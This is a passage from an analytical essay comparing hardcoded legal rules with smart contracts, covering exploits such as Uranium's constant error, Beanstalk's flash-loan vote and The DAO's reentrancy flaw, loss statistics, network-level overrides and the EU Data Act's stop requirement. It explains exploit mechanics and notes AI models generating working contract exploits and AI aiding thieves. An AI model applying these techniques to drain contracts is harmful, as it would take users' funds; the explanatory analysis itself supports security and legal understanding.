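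A fixed program's accuracy depends largely on whether the agency already records the facts needed to apply the rule. Applying Regulation 54 requires knowing how much money arrived and when, and employers report both. Australia's statute was based on fortnightly income, but the program had an annual figure. Michigan's program had to determine whether someone had lied, but it had only conflicting records. The Australian and Michigan programs filled the gap with an assumption, which the agencies treated as fact.

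One advantage of fixed programs is that their mistakes tend to share a cause. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could cancel every debt based on it and refund the money. Errors by hundreds of officials would have been much harder to trace. But somebody has to find the cause, and appeals are a slow way to do it. Tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running, but each ruling helped only one person, and the department kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

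The royal commission therefore recommended that agencies explain in plain language how automated decisions work, and publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also wanted a clear way for the people affected to seek review, and a public body with the power to audit such systems. An outside expert who saw the line of code that divided a year's income by 26 could have objected to it before the department sent any demands.

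## How smart contracts have been exploited

The royal commission on Robodebt wanted agencies to publish their code so that outsiders could find the mistakes. Anyone can already inspect a smart contract's code on a public blockchain, including thieves, who can earn far more from a mistake than an auditor can. The record of these thefts is therefore a harsh test of automatically executed rules.

Many of the thefts had little to do with the rules, though, so it helps to sort them by what failed. In a coding error, the program differs from its specification, the precise statement of what it should do. In a specification gap, the program meets its specification, but its makers wanted something else. In an access theft, someone steals a key or tricks an authorised person into signing, and the program itself may be sound.

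Coding errors resemble Robodebt's averaging, and specification gaps resemble Universal Credit's payday rule, which the computer applied correctly. Access thefts are more like forging a signature on a cheque, which is weak evidence about whether the law of cheques is good. Specification gaps matter most here because the objection from purpose predicts them.

### A constant that changed in two places out of three

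Uranium Finance was an exchange built from smart contracts on BNB Chain, a blockchain that runs the same kind of programs as Ethereum. Each of its pools held two kinds of token, and traders swapped one for the other. Its developers adapted the code of Uniswap V2, a popular exchange on Ethereum.

Uniswap protects each pool by rejecting any swap that would reduce the product of its two token balances. If a pool holds 1,000 of token A and 1,000 of token B, the product is 1,000,000. A trader who adds one A can take out slightly less than one B.

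The contract also charges a fee of 0.3%. It works in whole numbers, so it multiplies the new balances by 1,000 before subtracting the fee. To compensate, it multiplies the old product by 1,000 squared. Hephyrius.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, sets this check beside Uranium's version. In simplified notation:

```
Uniswap:
(1,000 x new_A - 3 x paid_A) x (1,000 x new_B - 3 x paid_B)
    >= old_A x old_B x 1,000 x 1,000

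Uranium:
(10,000 x new_A - 16 x paid_A) x (10,000 x new_B - 16 x paid_B)
    >= old_A x old_B x 1,000 x 1,000
```

Uranium's fee was 0.16%, which needs a finer scale, so 1,000 became 10,000 for both balances. The developers forgot to change the last line. The left side is now 100 million times the new product, but the right side is still only one million times the old product. Leaving the fee aside, the check has become:

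```
100 x new product >= old product
```

A swap could therefore cut the product to a hundredth of its former value and still pass. Nor did the damage stop at one swap, because the next check started from the reduced product:

| Step | A in the pool | B in the pool | Product | Uniswap's check | Uranium's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | | |
| Trader pays 1 A and takes 990 B | 1,001 | 10 | 10,010 | Fails | Passes |
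| Trader pays 1 B and takes 990 A | 11 | 11 | 121 | Fails | Passes |

In this invented example, the trader pays in two tokens and leaves with 1,980. On 28 April 2021, an attacker used much the same method on 26 pairs of tokens and took more than $50 million. Hephyrius.eth later wrote a demonstration attack in under 50 lines of code and ran it on a copy of the blockchain, where it took over $16 million from a single pair. rekt.news' *Uranium Finance* traces the theft to the same unchanged constant.

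The code violated its specification, the product rule, and no theory of purpose is needed to see that. A clerk checking the swap with a calculator would have refused it. Uniswap has handled hundreds of billions of dollars in trades using its version of the check.

Other coding errors more closely resemble mistakes in applying a contract's terms. In October 2026 an attacker exploited a loan pool on Avalanche, another blockchain. According to the security firm SlowMist's incident database, the program counted a scheduled repayment as received once the day changed, although no money had arrived. That restored about $1 million of credit, which the attacker borrowed a second time. The error was in how the code defined payment, a definition the late-fee program also needed.

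### A majority that lasted one transaction

Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady price. People who deposited tokens received votes on proposals, and each proposal was itself a program that the contract would run if it passed. Most proposals went through a slower procedure, but Halborn, a security firm, describes an emergency route that needed a two-thirds vote and a wait of 24 hours. Roughly:

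```
if hours_since_proposal >= 24 and votes_for >= 2/3 x all_votes:
    run(proposal)
```

In April 2022 someone deposited enough tokens to submit a proposal that would transfer the project's assets to themselves. A day later they took out flash loans, which require no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the whole transaction fails and the lender loses nothing.

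Beanstalk's attacker used flash loans that included $350 million in the stablecoin Dai, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts the total borrowed at over a billion dollars. In a single transaction, the attacker exchanged the borrowed money for votes, used them to pass a proposal, collected Beanstalk's assets and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million.

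A simplified calculation shows why this was so cheap. Suppose each dollar deposited gives one vote and the other members have deposited $90 million. An attacker would need to deposit $180 million to hold two-thirds of the votes. If lenders charge 0.1%, borrowing that much for one transaction would cost $180,000. The winning proposal would then send the attacker the borrowed $180 million and the other members' $90 million. A larger fund would require a larger loan, but the fee would still be 0.2% of the amount stolen.

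The voting code worked as written. In a summary of the attack quoted by The Paypers, Beanstalk's team admitted that nobody had designed the vote count to resist flash loans. The contract counted votes at a single instant. Presumably its makers wanted a two-thirds vote to show that most of the people with money at stake supported a proposal, and the day's wait to give them time to read it. The attacker had no lasting stake, and the wait applied to the proposal but not to the votes.

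A judge reading for purpose would probably find the Beanstalk case easy, because the voting majority existed only for a single transaction. Evelyn Gregory lost her tax case over a corporation that had existed for six days.

The obvious repair is to count only votes that people held at some fixed earlier time. This would have stopped the attack, because a flash loan can't give the borrower votes at an earlier time. But a wealthy buyer could still acquire a majority for a week, pass a similar proposal and sell. The makers might then cap how much any proposal can pay out, but the cap would prevent them from moving the entire fund to safety in a real emergency. As with the "unless" clause for the park, each repair needs somebody to say more about what the vote is for.

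Still, the failure of Beanstalk's makers to capture their purpose doesn't show that nobody could have done so. Flash loans were already known in 2022, and a more careful team might well have caught the problem. The firm that audited Beanstalk said that the code the attacker exploited was different from the code it had examined, although the developers disputed this, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

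### When nobody wrote the specification down

Many exploits are harder to classify, usually because the developers never wrote down the specification. On 3 November 2025 an attacker took $128.64 million from Balancer V2, another exchange, in under 30 minutes and across six blockchains (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025, *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*). The attacker exploited a function that always rounded down, even where it should have rounded up. The developers knew about the rounding, and according to rekt.news' *Balancer*, a comment in the code described the effect as "expected to be minimal".

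Rounding errors were negligible for large balances. Rounding 1,000,000.9 down to 1,000,000 loses about a millionth of the amount, but rounding 8.9 down to 8 loses about a tenth. The attacker arranged long batches of swaps with balances small enough for the errors to matter, used them to push down the price of the pool's own token, and repeatedly bought it at the lower price.

The rounding was a coding error if the specification said that no series of swaps may drain value from the pool. But the developers had considered the rounding and accepted it, so in that respect the code matched their decision. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) concludes that rounding in the pool's favour, the old rule of thumb, is no longer enough. It advises developers to write down the properties their contracts must preserve and test them.

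Specialists also disagree about Euler Finance, a lending service that went from solvent to $197 million short between 08:56 and 09:00 on 13 March 2023. Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, argue that the code ran exactly as intended and that the intention was flawed. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, lists Euler among the cases whose cause a code audit could in principle have covered. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a missing safeguard counts as a coding error only if someone had specified that it should be there.

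Price manipulation is a common and clearer kind of specification gap. Suppose a contract lends up to 80% of the market value of a borrower's collateral, and an oracle supplies the price of the latest trade. A borrower deposits a million tokens that trade at $1. Few people trade this token, so the borrower can push its price to $5 by spending $300,000 on it. The contract now values the collateral at $5 million and lends $4 million. The borrower never repays the loan, the price falls back to $1, and the lender loses $3 million.

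The oracle in this example reported a real price, but the latest price is not always what a lender means by "value", an open-textured word. The 2022 exploit of the exchange Mango Markets, which later led to a court case, also relied on an inflated price. Beyer counts 43 cases of price manipulation between January 2022 and March 2026, with losses of $666 million.

### How much each kind has cost

The largest thefts exploited people rather than code. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.44 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by tricking employees into approving a disguised change to the contract that held its reserves. Auditors had checked the contract but not the screen employees used to approve the change.

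Binance, the world's largest exchange, lost far more on 29 October 2026. An attacker apparently took over an engineer's laptop and used it to submit withdrawals (Roberts, 2026, *The $6.3 billion Binance hack*). Binance later said the attack involved a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The FBI blames North Korea.

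No official body seems to publish losses by cause, so the best figures come from security firms. Beyer, who works at one, classified 218 incidents from the rekt.news archive. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) and TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) cover later months. BeInCrypto's *Hacken’s Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* (2026) gives Hacken's figures for the first quarter.

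| Period | Source | All losses | Flaws in contracts | Keys, people and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Beyer | $2.36 billion | At most $0.69 billion (29%) | $1.67 billion (71%) |
| April to June 2025 | Hacken | $1,030.5 million | $263.1 million (26%) | $290.6 million (28%) |
| January to March 2026 | Hacken | $482.6 million | $86.2 million (18%) | At least $306 million (63%) |
| April to June 2026 | Hacken | $763.9 million | $87.7 million (11%) | $674.9 million (88%) |
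| January to June 2026 | TRM Labs | $972 million | At most $233 million (24%) | About $739 million (76%) |

The "at most" figures are what remains after subtracting the last column, so they include some losses with other causes. Hacken's rows don't always add up because the company puts some losses under other headings.

The firms also define their categories differently. Beyer counts attacks on voting, like the one on Beanstalk, among the human causes, although Beanstalk's vote was a clear example of a specification gap. This makes little difference because voting attacks account for only 2.7% of losses over the whole period. Totals also vary. Fortune (2025) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis estimates losses of more than $3.4 billion for 2025, about $1 billion more than Beyer's figure.

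Losses later in 2026 shift the balance further away from contract flaws. The $6.3 billion from Binance is about 36 times what Hacken attributes to contract flaws in the first half of the year. In November, 11 breaches of digital wallets accounted for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million lost, according to CertiK figures reported in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026).

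Counting incidents instead of dollars gives a different picture. TRM Labs classed 125 of the 207 hacks in the first half of 2026 as contract exploits, and only about 15% as attacks on infrastructure such as keys and signing systems. The median hack took about $219,000. Contract flaws are common, and the losses from them are usually small, with a few large exceptions. For a question about law, the number of failures probably matters more than the amount lost, which depends heavily on how much money was in the contract.

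These figures still don't separate coding errors from specification gaps. Rezaei and colleagues come closest to doing so. They examined 50 of the most damaging exploits between 2022 and early 2025, including only those that involved a flaw in a contract. They traced 28% to ordinary coding weaknesses, 24% to unsound economic design or logic, 24% to failures in upgrades, key management or voting, and 24% to reliance on outside data or other contracts that turned out to be unsafe.

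So even where a contract was flawed, ordinary coding weaknesses account for little more than a quarter of the cases. The design category consists largely of specification gaps, and so do many of the cases involving outside data, because they include price manipulation. At a rough guess, specification gaps are at least as common as coding errors among large exploits. The estimate can't be firmer because most of these attacks combined several weaknesses, and only 19 of the 50 depended on a code defect alone.

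Access thefts also have some bearing on hardcoding. At Bybit the signatures were genuine, but the contract could not check whether the signers understood what they had signed. A bank might have telephoned them before releasing a billion dollars. The theft is stronger evidence against finality, the claim that nobody should be able to override the result, than against the claim that code can apply a rule.

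### What a proof can and cannot rule out

Programmers can find coding errors through formal verification, the method that Catala's developers used on their compiler. Someone first states a property of the program as a formula. A tool then translates the program into logic and tries to prove that the property holds for every possible input and every state the program can reach, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. If the property is false, the tool can often produce a counterexample.

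For Uranium the property would be that no swap reduces the product:

```
for every swap:  new_A x new_B >= old_A x old_B
```

The attempted proof would have failed, and a good tool would have returned a counterexample like the swap of 1 A for 990 B. The developers could then have found the leftover 1,000 before anyone deposited money.

For Beanstalk, the natural property to prove is that the contract runs an emergency proposal only if at least 24 hours have passed and at least two-thirds of the votes support it. The proof would succeed, but it would not rule out the attack, which met both conditions. If someone added another property, such as that nobody may vote with tokens acquired in the same transaction, a tool would immediately show that the code violates it. But a person has to think of that property first, and anyone who had thought of it could have changed the voting rule instead.

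Formal verification can therefore show that code meets its specification but not that the specification serves its purpose, because a formal statement of the purpose would be another specification. It can still help people write specifications that better match their purpose. Writing out the properties a program should have makes people think about what they want, as the lawyers and programmers working on Catala found, and a short list of properties is easier to read than a long program.

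A proof also rests on assumptions about the world outside the program. In December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned users to treat a piece of cryptography as insecure. Tornado Cash, a privacy service, depends on that cryptography. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that the service held about $491 million and that nobody can change its contracts. A correct proof about those contracts would have assumed that the cryptography was sound.

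Audits, in which experts read the code, cover more than proofs but give less certainty. Of Beyer's 218 incidents, 105 hit projects that had published at least one audit. This doesn't mean audits are useless, because most of the losses came from things auditors don't examine, such as how employees store keys, and some projects changed their code after the audit. Automated tools have similar limits. Beyer cites a study by Chaliasos and colleagues that tested five security tools against 127 major attacks and found they would have prevented only a minority.

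### What AI systems can find

AI systems now find many of these flaws. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that ten models had together produced working exploits for 207 of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. Two of the models also searched 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws, worth $3,694 in all. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released a benchmark called EVMbench. The best model exploited just over 70% of the flaws in it, while a model from roughly six months earlier exploited about a third. Models did less well when asked to list every flaw in a program. More capable models have since replaced all of these.

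TRM Labs thinks AI helped attackers choose targets and design exploits for two thefts in April 2026 totaling almost $600 million, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026).

These results matter for specification gaps because a system can search for profitable sequences of transactions without a specification. A developer who ran such a search before launching a contract like Beanstalk might discover the flash-loan attack without having thought of a property that forbids it. This is probably the most promising way to detect specification gaps in contracts that hold money. It is less useful for a statute, where the harm may be that a widow pays too much tax or a student receives a false debt, and no account balance shows the error.

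### How far the comparison with law goes

The record of smart contract exploits makes hardcoding look more dangerous in several ways than it would be in a legal system. Balancer's attacker needed less than half an hour, and Beanstalk's needed only one transaction. Evelyn Gregory's tax scheme took several days, and she then reported the gain on a return under her own name, so the government had plenty of time to object. Blockchain attackers usually hide behind an address, although prosecutors have identified some of them, including the defendants in the Uranium and Mango Markets cases.

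Recovering the money is also difficult. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) reports that about $45 million of more than $125 million was recovered. A tax authority that hardcoded a rule could still require names, delay large refunds and reclaim money later, so it would probably lose much less to a flaw like Uranium's than a contract that pays anonymous users immediately.

The record also leaves out contracts that never failed. Beyer cites a study by Perez and Livshits, which found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Most of the flagged flaws may be harmless, or many of the contracts may have held too little to be worth robbing, since the money at risk was concentrated in a small number of them. Ethereum and BNB Chain account for 89% of the incidents, and Beyer notes that this could be because other blockchains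 are safer or because they hold less money. No failure rate for smart contracts in general is therefore available, and one can't be calculated from a list of thefts or a list of contracts that survived.

In another respect, the record makes hardcoding look safer than it is, because thieves search only for mistakes they can profit from. An attacker has no reason to look for a flaw like the cupcake program's, which benefits the shop at the customer's expense. Nobody would have exploited Robodebt's averaging either. A rule that is too harsh on the people it covers can run for years without appearing in any firm's loss statistics.

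Smart contracts are also unusually well suited to hardcoding, because their makers choose the rules and can mostly keep to closed concepts. Beanstalk's emergency rule used only closed concepts, but its makers still failed to specify who should count as a voter. Programmers who encode a statute face the same kind of omission, and they must also handle words like "home" and "reasonable" that no ledger defines.

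## How smart contracts are repaired and overridden

After an exploit, the people who run a blockchain have to decide whether to accept what the code did. Their decisions are the most direct evidence on finality, the claim that nobody should be able to override a program's result. In the first big test, most of them gave up finality within five weeks, even though many of them had chosen blockchains to get away from human discretion.

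### The DAO

The German company Slock.it launched The DAO, an investment fund without managers, on Ethereum in April 2016. Investors bought tokens with ether and used them to vote on which projects to finance. According to course materials from Digital AI Finance, about 11,000 people invested around $150 million, roughly 14% of all the ether then in existence.

The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it. Under the terms quoted in Fortune (2016), no document could add "any additional obligations or guarantees beyond those set forth in the DAO's code". Investors therefore agreed to the code even if they relied on the plain-English explanation and misunderstood the program.

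Investors who disliked the majority's choices could leave by "splitting", which moved their share into a new fund. In simplified form:

```
def split(investor):
    move_to_new_fund(investor.balance)
    pay_reward(investor)        # runs the investor's own program
    investor.balance = 0
```

The last two lines are in the wrong order. On Ethereum an investor can be a program, and sending it a payment makes its code run. The attacker wrote a program that called `split` again whenever it received a payment. The first call had not yet set the balance to zero, so the second call moved the same share again. For an investor with 100 ether, three calls would go like this:

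| Step | Recorded balance | Total moved to the new fund |
|---|---|---|
| First call moves the share, then pays the reward | 100 | 100 |
| The payment triggers a second call | 100 | 200 |
| The second payment triggers a third call | 100 | 300 |
| The attacker's program stops, and each call finishes | 0 | 300 |

Setting the balance to zero before paying would have prevented this. Digital AI Finance reports that a researcher, Peter Vessenes, publicly described the weakness on 9 June. Slock.it prepared a correction for the next version of the software, but nobody could change the version that held the money. On 17 June the attacker began draining the money and took 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. Volunteers then used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

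The next day, someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter describing the extra ether as a reward that the code offered for splitting. The writer said they had "rightfully claimed" it and threatened legal action against anyone who took it back. The letter's cryptographic signature was invalid, so the writer may have been an impostor. The argument was still fairly good under the fund's own terms, which made the code the only specification. By ordinary standards, though, the flaw was a coding error, since nobody meant investors to withdraw the same share repeatedly.

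### Whether to take the money back

The new fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Gerard, in *The DAO*, reports that some denied there had been a theft, because the code had permitted what the attacker did and the attacker's intent was irrelevant. Others thought the system would be trustworthy only if it let badly written contracts fail. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* summarises the more practical argument made by supporters of a reversal, that Ethereum was a year old and a loss this large might have ended it.

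They first considered a "soft fork", in which the computers running Ethereum would refuse any transaction that touched the attacker's fund. Gerard explains that this would have been dangerous because a computer often cannot tell what a program will touch until it has run the program. Anyone could therefore have sent long calculations that touched the fund only in their last step. The network would have done all the work before rejecting each transaction, and enough of these transactions would have brought the network to a halt.

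The remaining option was a "hard fork", a change to the ledger's own rules. In an informal vote weighted by the ether each voter held, 87% supported it, according to Osterrieder (2025), or 85% according to The Block. Osterrieder puts turnout at 5.5%, so less than 5% of the possible vote backed the change. Many of the voters had presumably invested in The DAO and wanted their money back.

The vote was not binding, so the outcome depended on which software people chose to run. On 20 July 2016, at block 1,920,000, most of the network adopted a version that moved The DAO's ether, including the attacker's share, into a contract from which investors could collect refunds. The change left everyone else's transactions as they were.

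A minority kept running the old software, and on their chain, now called Ethereum Classic, the code's result stood. By September its tokens were worth $119 million, making it the sixth-largest cryptocurrency (Fortune 2016), and the attacker reportedly still controlled about 5% of the tokens. Crafa concludes from the fork that nobody is willing to treat a security error as part of the contract once large sums are at stake. That is slightly too strong, because the people who stayed on Ethereum Classic were willing, though they were few and most had probably not lost much in The DAO.

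### An accident that nobody reversed

Parity Technologies, co-founded by Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, made a popular wallet that required several people to approve each payment. The wallets were small programs that relied on one shared program for most of their functions. In July 2017, after thieves exploited the shared program, Parity released a new version but left its "owner" unset. In November a user made himself the owner and then called the function that deletes the program, apparently without understanding the effect. This locked 587 wallets holding about 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million.

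The case for a rescue was stronger than The DAO's in one way, because no attacker had a rival claim to the money and restoring the missing program would have taken nothing from anyone. In April 2018, a developer at Parity formally proposed restoring it. In another vote weighted by ether, about 55% opposed the proposal and 39% supported it. Parity said it would not split the network over the issue, and the wallets stayed locked.

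Several differences might explain this. The locked ether was about half a percent of the total supply, compared with 14% for The DAO, which meant far fewer voters had a stake in it. More than half belonged to another project of Wood's, and some people thought a company that had made two serious mistakes with the same wallet should bear the cost. There was also no deadline, because nobody could take the money. And by 2018 Ethereum had more to lose from a second split. These reasons are understandable, but they concern who lost the money and how much, not a principle about code. Ethereum also didn't reverse the far larger Bybit theft in 2025, where the thieves were already moving the stolen ether among other people's transactions.

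### Freezing first and voting later

Newer networks have intervened much faster. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The fault was in Cetus's program, not in Sui itself. Sui relies on validators, who confirm transactions and have influence in proportion to the tokens staked with them. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* reports that the validators quickly edited a configuration file so that their computers would reject anything the attacker's accounts sent. They did not hold a vote first.

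Validators then voted on whether to return the money, under rules set out in Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025). They could vote yes, no or abstain. The yes and no votes together had to represent more than half of the stake, and the Foundation's stake did not count. Token holders who disagreed with their validator could move their tokens to another one. The vote ended early, with 90.9% of the stake in favour. An upgrade then let a specified address act as the attacker for exactly two transactions, without the attacker's signature. These sent the funds to a wallet that required four of six keys, with Cetus, the Foundation and a security auditor holding two each.

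Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares this with The DAO. One difference is that a "no" vote on Sui would have cancelled the transfer but left the validators' filter in place until they chose to remove it, so the vote could not have given the attacker the money. The important decision, to impose the filter, had come before the vote. The community set aside one program's result by a procedure that another program defined. The Foundation warned that its summary of the voting rules was only approximate and that "the authoritative description remains the smart contract source code".

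In April 2026 a much smaller group intervened on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and records them on Ethereum. Attackers had stolen $292 million from a service called Kelp DAO by exploiting a bridge, which is software that moves tokens between blockchains, and had left some of the proceeds on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's 12-member Security Council can change the network's core contracts in an emergency. Nine members voted to act, according to index.vn. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* adds that law enforcement had given the council information about the attacker's identity.

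The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of an attacker's account. The council added a function to one of the network's contracts that could send a transaction in someone else's name, used it to move the ether, and then restored the original contract.

Releasing the ether was far slower. In May, token holders voted 90.96% in favour of releasing it to a recovery fund for the victims (The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026)). Bankless points out that at least 35 days of further votes and waiting periods remained after that vote. By then a court was also involved, because people with unpaid judgments against North Korea had claimed the ether as North Korean property.

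| Case | Stolen or locked | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | About $60 million | Everyone who ran Ethereum's software, after an informal vote | Investors could collect refunds, except on Ethereum Classic |
| Parity, 2017 | About $150 million | Ether holders, in an informal vote | Still locked |
| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | Validators, who froze the money and then voted | $162 million returned |
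| Kelp DAO, 2026 | $292 million | Nine people, then a vote of token holders | $71 million frozen on Arbitrum |

All three interventions depended on the money staying within the network's reach. Sui's validators saved nearly three-quarters of what Cetus lost because the attacker was slow to move it. Arbitrum's council froze only about a quarter of Kelp DAO's loss because the attackers had left only that much there. The interventions people hear about mostly follow large thefts. A small shop that loses $5,000 to a faulty contract cannot expect a network to change its rules.

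### Upgrades, pauses and juries

Many contracts have a means of override from the start, so that nobody has to change the network. The most powerful is the ability to upgrade. A contract's code is permanent, but programmers can split it in two. Users deal with a "proxy", which holds the money and the records and takes its instructions from a second program. Replacing the second program changes the rules:

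```
def any_request(request):
    run(current_program, request)

def upgrade(new_program):
    if caller == administrator:
        current_program = new_program
```

If The DAO had worked this way, Slock.it could have corrected the order of the two lines before the attack. It could also have installed a program that paid all the ether to itself, using the same kind of power that the Bybit thieves used.

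Mehdi Salehi, Jeremy Clark and Mohammad Mannan of Concordia University tried in 2022 to count the upgradeable contracts on Ethereum. Among 1.4 million proxies, they identified 8,225 unique upgradeable ones. In about half of these, a single ordinary account controlled upgrades, and in about 14% a group of key holders did. The count is a poor guide to how much money is at stake, because one lending service may hold more than thousands of abandoned experiments. But it suggests that one stolen key is often enough to override an upgradeable contract.

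A pause key is weaker, because its holder can stop withdrawals or trading for a while but can't rewrite the terms. The companies that issue the two largest dollar stablecoins can similarly freeze the tokens at a particular address, and they regularly do so at the request of the police.

Some contracts leave changes to a vote of token holders, usually with a waiting period. This spreads power more widely, but Beanstalk's attacker borrowed the votes needed to pass a proposal. A guardian with a veto could have blocked that proposal during its 24-hour wait, if the guardian had read and understood its code.

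On-chain arbitration comes closest to a court. Suppose a client locks a designer's fee in a contract and then refuses to approve the work. With a service such as Kleros, either side can call for a jury. The program draws jurors at random from people who have deposited tokens. The jurors look at the evidence and vote, and the majority decides where the fee goes. Jurors in the majority are paid, and those in the minority lose part of their deposit. A dissatisfied party can pay for an appeal to a larger jury.

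Using jurors puts interpreters back into the contract and gives them an odd incentive, because they earn money by predicting how the others will vote. Like other people who have to coordinate, jurors may keep closer to a rule's wording than a judge would.

In 2025, holders of a token called UMA had to decide for Polymarket, a betting site, whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. People had traded more than $200 million on the answer. He had appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit, but the token holders ruled that he had not worn one. No oracle could have avoided the problem, because "suit" has an open texture and the bettors had not agreed on what counts as one.

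Crafa's contracts name an authority that takes legal responsibility for dealing with a court or an official dispute service, whereas an anonymous jury is accountable to no one outside the program.

### A legal duty to provide a stop button

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act requires a way to stop smart contracts that automatically carry out data-sharing agreements, such as one that sends a factory's machine readings to a repair firm each day for a fee. According to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*, the seller of such a contract must make it robust, control who has access to it, keep records and include functions that can stop or interrupt it. The code must also be consistent with the agreement it carries out.

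The EU Data Act's consistency requirement is the reverse of The DAO's terms. It assumes that the parties have an agreement apart from the code, and that the code is wrong if the two differ. According to Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act for smart contract operators?*, the seller certifies that the code meets the requirement, without an outside check.

The blockchain industry objected mainly to the stop function, which it called a "kill switch". The objection seems exaggerated. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, says that stopping a contract implies the consent of both parties, and a few lines of code could require both signatures:

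```
def stop():
    if signed(data_holder) and signed(recipient):
        active = False
```

A correction that both parties must sign leaves the ledger's history intact and gives no outsider any power. It is a weak safeguard, though, because a firm that profits from an error can refuse to sign. It is also hard to apply to contracts that nobody controls and thousands of people use, because there is no obvious pair of parties to ask.

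In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026) supported the deletion, calling the provision impracticable. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, kept the deletion, arguing that terms like "robustness" lacked clear definitions and that a stop mechanism might be incompatible with ledgers nobody can alter. Benifei (2026), in *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs*, urged the European Parliament to keep the article, arguing that deleting it would remove minimum safeguards from automated data sharing.

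The AI part of the package has been in force since July 2026, but the data part, which includes the smart-contract proposal, is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February. Article 36 remains in force until the two sides reach a deal and the change takes effect.

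### The return of the trusted party

Critics of all these powers accurately describe them as bringing back the trusted parties that smart contracts were supposed to remove. Crafa argues that blockchains never removed trust, and only moved it to the miners, programmers, companies and foundations that keep them running. Commenting on the Arbitrum council's announcement, Robby Greenfield praised the rescue but noted that nine people had shown they could act in the name of any address, a power he called "effectively unlimited". Another commenter thought the council had acted within a narrow scope. Greenfield has the better argument, because the council chose to limit itself to one account.

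How much this matters depends on what a user wanted to avoid. A user who mainly feared that two judges would read a contract differently has lost very little, because nearly all transactions still go through without anyone reviewing them. Nine people in different places are also harder to corrupt than one judge, which helps users who feared bribery or threats. But those nine can act overnight, without hearing from the person whose account they empty. If officials can help persuade them to freeze stolen money, a government might one day persuade them to freeze a dissident's money too.

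Splitting the powers reduces the risk. A contract could let a guardian stop payments for three days but never move money, and allow changes to the code only after a vote and a two-week wait, so that anyone who dislikes the new terms can withdraw first. But the wait also delays urgent repairs. The DAO's weakness was public for eight days before the attack, so a two-week wait would have been too long unless the guardian had kept extending the pause. A guardian who can do that indefinitely can freeze everyone's money for as long as they choose.

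Users can still choose contracts that nobody can change, such as Tornado Cash's. They then don't have to trust an administrator, but nobody can repair a flaw in the code.

In practice, the larger networks now treat code somewhat as Schauer's judges treat rules, departing from it only when the result is bad enough. But judges hear both sides and give reasons that bind them to some extent in the next case. Several people on Arbitrum's forum asked the council to publish criteria for when it may act. Such criteria would help, but they would need words like "emergency" and "stolen", which someone would have to interpret.

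## How courts have treated exploits of smart contracts

Arbitrum's council could freeze the ether without defining "stolen", but a criminal court has to be more exact. US federal law has no specific offence of exploiting a smart contract, so prosecutors choose from older offences, each with its own elements, or facts they must prove beyond reasonable doubt. The federal court in Manhattan has held three trials over such exploits since 2024, and differences in the charges explain the seemingly inconsistent results.

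### The Mango Markets loan

Mango Markets was an exchange and lending service built from smart contracts on the Solana blockchain. Customers could deposit tokens, bet on prices and borrow against the value of their accounts. An oracle supplied the prices from other exchanges.

On 11 October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg, trading from Puerto Rico, put about $5 million into each of two Mango accounts. One account then sold the other roughly 480 million "perpetuals", contracts that gain value when the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, goes up. As he was on both sides of the bet, whatever one account won the other would lose. He next bought MNGO itself on the exchanges that fed the oracle. Few people traded the token, and within about half an hour its price went from around 4 cents to more than 50. At 50 cents, the winning account's gain was:

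```
480 million x ($0.50 - $0.04) = about $221 million
```

The losing account owed the same amount but held only its $5 million, and Eisenberg could abandon it. Mango's contracts let him borrow against the winning account, so he withdrew more than $110 million that other customers had deposited. The price then collapsed, and so did the value of the collateral.

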